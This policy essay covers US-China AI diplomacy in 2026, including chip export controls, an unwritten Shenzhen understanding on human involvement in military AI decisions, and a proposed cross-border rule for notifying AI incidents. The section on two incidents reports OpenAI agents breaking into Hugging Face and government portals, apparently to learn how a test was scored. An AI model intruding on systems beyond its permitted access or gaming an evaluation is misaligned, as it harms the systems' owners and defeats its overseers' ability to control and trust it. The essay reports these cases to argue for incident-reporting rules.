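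The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. As of May 2026, it had recently eased some of these controls, including those on Nvidia's H200, and China had suspended its own controls on rare earths until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The two governments can evidently trade export concessions, but these are easy to reverse. After smuggling allegations, American officials introduced rules to stop Chinese companies from renting high-end chips in other countries' data centres.

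For American officials, export controls have a great advantage over an agreement because they slow China without needing its consent. Gulf News reports that the latest controls have held back some Chinese models. But they also push Chinese companies to use domestic chips. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next main model on in-house chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, although he thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

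This trend could make an agreement harder to reach and to verify. American officials could now offer more chips in exchange for inspections of the data centres that receive them, but that offer will be worth less each year if Chinese companies can buy adequate chips from Huawei. Tracking tools that Nvidia builds into its products would also miss a growing share of China's computing power, so inspectors would need cooperation from Chinese manufacturers. Officials who hope to bargain with chips therefore have a reason to do so soon, though Congress is unwilling to reward China while investigating smuggling.

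### Military use

On 20 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed the day before that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. No written statement from the talks includes this apparent major concession, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In China's official account, Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control", but the account doesn't mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

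The two governments haven't said publicly what counts as a major military action or as human involvement. If an AI system proposed 500 targets and a commander approved them all in ten minutes, a person would have been involved in every decision, but for an average of only 1.2 seconds. A stricter rule might require someone to examine the evidence for each target, but commanders would be reluctant to follow it if they expected the enemy not to.

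Both countries' armed forces are trying to move faster with AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. The US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

The most encouraging evidence is that the two militaries still negotiate about accidents. Officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and unsafe encounters at sea and in the air in Shanghai later that month. Progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The Shenzhen understanding would be harder to verify than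 rules on unsafe encounters, because a pilot can see another aircraft come too close but nobody watching a missile can tell whether a person chose its target. The understanding may influence how officers think they ought to behave, but for now each side would have to trust the other to comply.

### Sovereignty, domestic politics and different fears

Neither government wants foreigners to have authority over its companies or data centres. This is a strong objection to a global regulator, but less so to a bilateral agreement. The two governments could agree on a rule and each enforce it on its own companies under its own law, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear limits and each applied them to its own forces. They would still need some way to check each other's compliance, but neither would have to obey a new institution.

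American politics could defeat even an agreement of that kind. Some Democrats want much more than Trump does. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for an urgent pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Others would attack any deal that seemed to help China. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political agreement rather than a treaty, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Disputes inside China's government are much harder for outsiders to observe, so its promises are hard to assess. The best answer to both problems is to choose commitments that a successor would want to keep anyway.

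Both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). They disagree more about other dangers. Bessent blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks and says American laboratories must stay at the frontier to defend against them. Chinese officials see exclusion from the technology as a danger in itself.

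Open-weight models make this disagreement hard to avoid. Xi promotes open-source AI as a way for poorer countries to avoid relying on expensive Western systems. But developers can't recall these models once they are released, so a serious ban on helping people make weapons would restrict what Chinese companies may publish. China's government may be moving towards accepting such restrictions. Gulf News reports that it has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. American officials could treat that proposal as a starting point, though export controls don't necessarily cover what companies do within China.

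### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The bilateral record is short, and most of it consists of agreements to talk.

| Date | Meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | An exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | A statement that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A plan for an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
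| September 2026 | Trade officials, then Trump and Xi, in the United States | A first dialogue, and agreement on a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | An unwritten understanding on military decisions |
| 27 November 2026 | Planned date of the next dialogue | No announced result apparent by early December |

In Geneva, officials discussed AI's risks and governance, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector, according to a Chinese radio report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*. The nuclear statement six months later was more specific. Both governments could easily accept it because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither had to allow inspections.

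The Geneva series seems to have lapsed after Biden left office. China's commerce ministry called the talks of September 2026 the "first dialogue" on AI and said they took place within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the talks, according to the Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News*. Using the trade teams has some benefits, since they meet often and both countries' leaders listen to them. But they are not specialists in AI safety, and a tariff dispute could easily interrupt their work on it.

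ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts from the September summit. The texts match closely, and both include a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House uses the term SI, while the Chinese State Council uses AI. The United States promised another exchange "by November 2026", and China promised one in November.

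On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, and to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

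It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but United Daily News reported that the formal dialogue would follow on the 27th. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue happened or what it produced. Officials may have met quietly, or they may have missed the date both governments had set. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be an obvious occasion to announce a result.

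### Two incidents and a rule for reporting them

OpenAI's agents had already shown why governments might need such a channel. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then moved to contain them.

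METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how a test was scored. A foreign government is unlikely to have guessed that motive. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would have seen a large, coordinated intrusion from American servers on 11 July, and OpenAI couldn't have explained it for another nine days. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way.

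In the second case, the agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. The agents also got into several American government sites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. A channel between Washington and Beijing is poorly suited to the Australian case, because neither government was the victim there and the United States could have kept every promise to China without telling Australia anything.

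It is much less clear when OpenAI informed particular governments than when it informed the public. Not every government got a prompt and complete account. The European Commission was still asking for basic facts in November, nearly four months after the Hugging Face attack.

A notification rule would have to specify at least four things. The requirements in this table are only one possible version.

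| Part of the rule | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer's agents have entered someone else's system without permission, or the developer can't rule it out |
| Deadline | A first warning within 24 hours of the suspicion, and an update every three days |
| Recipient | The developer's own government, which at once tells the government of any affected country, through offices staffed day and night |
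| Content | When it happened, which systems the agents reached, whether they are still running, what data they took, and whether anyone ordered it |

The trigger matters most. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. If officials don't define the word, each government can decide after an embarrassing event that it didn't qualify. The trigger also shouldn't depend on knowing that the agents crossed a border, because a developer may need days to find out where they went.

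A short reporting deadline doesn't help until the developer notices the incident. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. If New York's 72-hour deadline and California's usual 15-day one had run from that date, reports would have been due on 23 July and 4 August, 12 and 24 days after the attack began. The 24-hour deadline in the table would have required a report two days sooner than New York's, but it would not have shortened the initial nine-day delay.

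Governments could shorten that delay by letting the victim start the process before anyone has accepted responsibility. After Hugging Face's announcement, for instance, officials could have asked every large developer to check its records within a day. Under a bilateral rule, Chinese officials could use the channel to send Washington the same request and get a reply within 24 hours, even if it said only that companies were still checking.

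A government might also use the channel to disguise an attack as an accident by a company's agents. The rule can't prevent that, but it can make the lie harder to sustain by requiring technical evidence and proof that the agents have stopped. A false report would also give the other government detailed claims to check against what it finds in its own systems.

For now, the companies do the first part of this task. The United States has no comprehensive federal law requiring developers to report such incidents, so American officials may have nothing to send through the channel unless OpenAI tells them or a state passes on a report. A domestic duty to report is therefore as important as the hotline, and Congress could create that duty without waiting for China.

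### What other countries can do by themselves

Countries that can't stop a training run in California or Hangzhou could still require hospitals, ministries and large companies to report suspected attacks by AI agents, and could share the reports with each other within a day. The timing of the Hugging Face disclosure suggests that these countries would sometimes learn of an attack before the agent's developer did. The more than 20 leaders who backed the Norwegian and Finnish call for incident reporting could start this without American or Chinese consent, but they would still need the developer's records to find out why an attack happened.

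A few middle powers also control something both sides need. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports that the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI, with a role for the United Nations. The Dutch minister also opposed an American bill to tighten controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and said the Netherlands decides such matters for itself.

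That gives the Netherlands some influence with both governments, but it would be risky to use. If the Netherlands refused to supply machines to countries that rejected safety rules, the United States could retaliate against Dutch trade and China could speed up its efforts to replace ASML. The threat would be more credible if Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which are also important to the chip supply, joined in making it. But most of these countries depend on American protection, so they are unlikely to use chips to pressure Washington.

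Other countries can contribute more safely through technical work. Britain and Singapore, for example, can test models, compare methods and offer both sides a definition of an AI incident. American and Chinese negotiators could more easily accept a neutral draft than one from each other. This would not overcome a refusal to cooperate, but it could save months once both sides were willing.

### Where a narrow agreement could hold

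Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Smaller agreements have a better chance if either government would want to keep them even while suspecting the other of cheating.

| Possible agreement | Would a government keep it despite suspicion? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People control nuclear weapons | Yes, for its own safety | Outsiders can't check |
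| Developers deny weapons help to terrorists and criminals | Yes, for its own safety | Open-weight models spread across borders |
| Governments warn each other of incidents | Often, because silence could look like an attack | A warning reveals weaknesses and causes embarrassment |
| Governments share methods of testing | Partly | A good test can show an attacker what to try |
| Developers stop at a certain level of capability | Probably not | A cheat could gain the lead |

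The second row is closest to what the two governments have already discussed. In May, American officials planned a protocol to keep "non-state actors" from getting the most powerful models, as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). If a Chinese company blocks a terrorist's request for help with a pathogen, people in China are safer whether or not American companies do the same. The payoffs are therefore quite different from those of the prisoner's dilemma.

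Sharing test methods needs more care, because a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons contains questions that would interest someone trying to build one, and each government would worry about revealing how well its own models do. Specialists could instead exchange the design of a test, such as how many attempts to allow and how to choose the people who judge the answers, while keeping the dangerous questions and the results secret. That would help ensure that when Chinese and American companies say they have tested a model, they mean roughly the same thing.

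Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin in November that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, a step beyond comparing tests. Each government could require its own developers to run the agreed tests and hold back a model until its safeguards worked, without letting in a foreign inspector. Neither could be sure that the other enforced the rule honestly, so neither would accept a very expensive one. But a requirement to test for biological weapons and uncontrolled agents would cost the companies little compared with what they already spend, and Trump might call it moderate.
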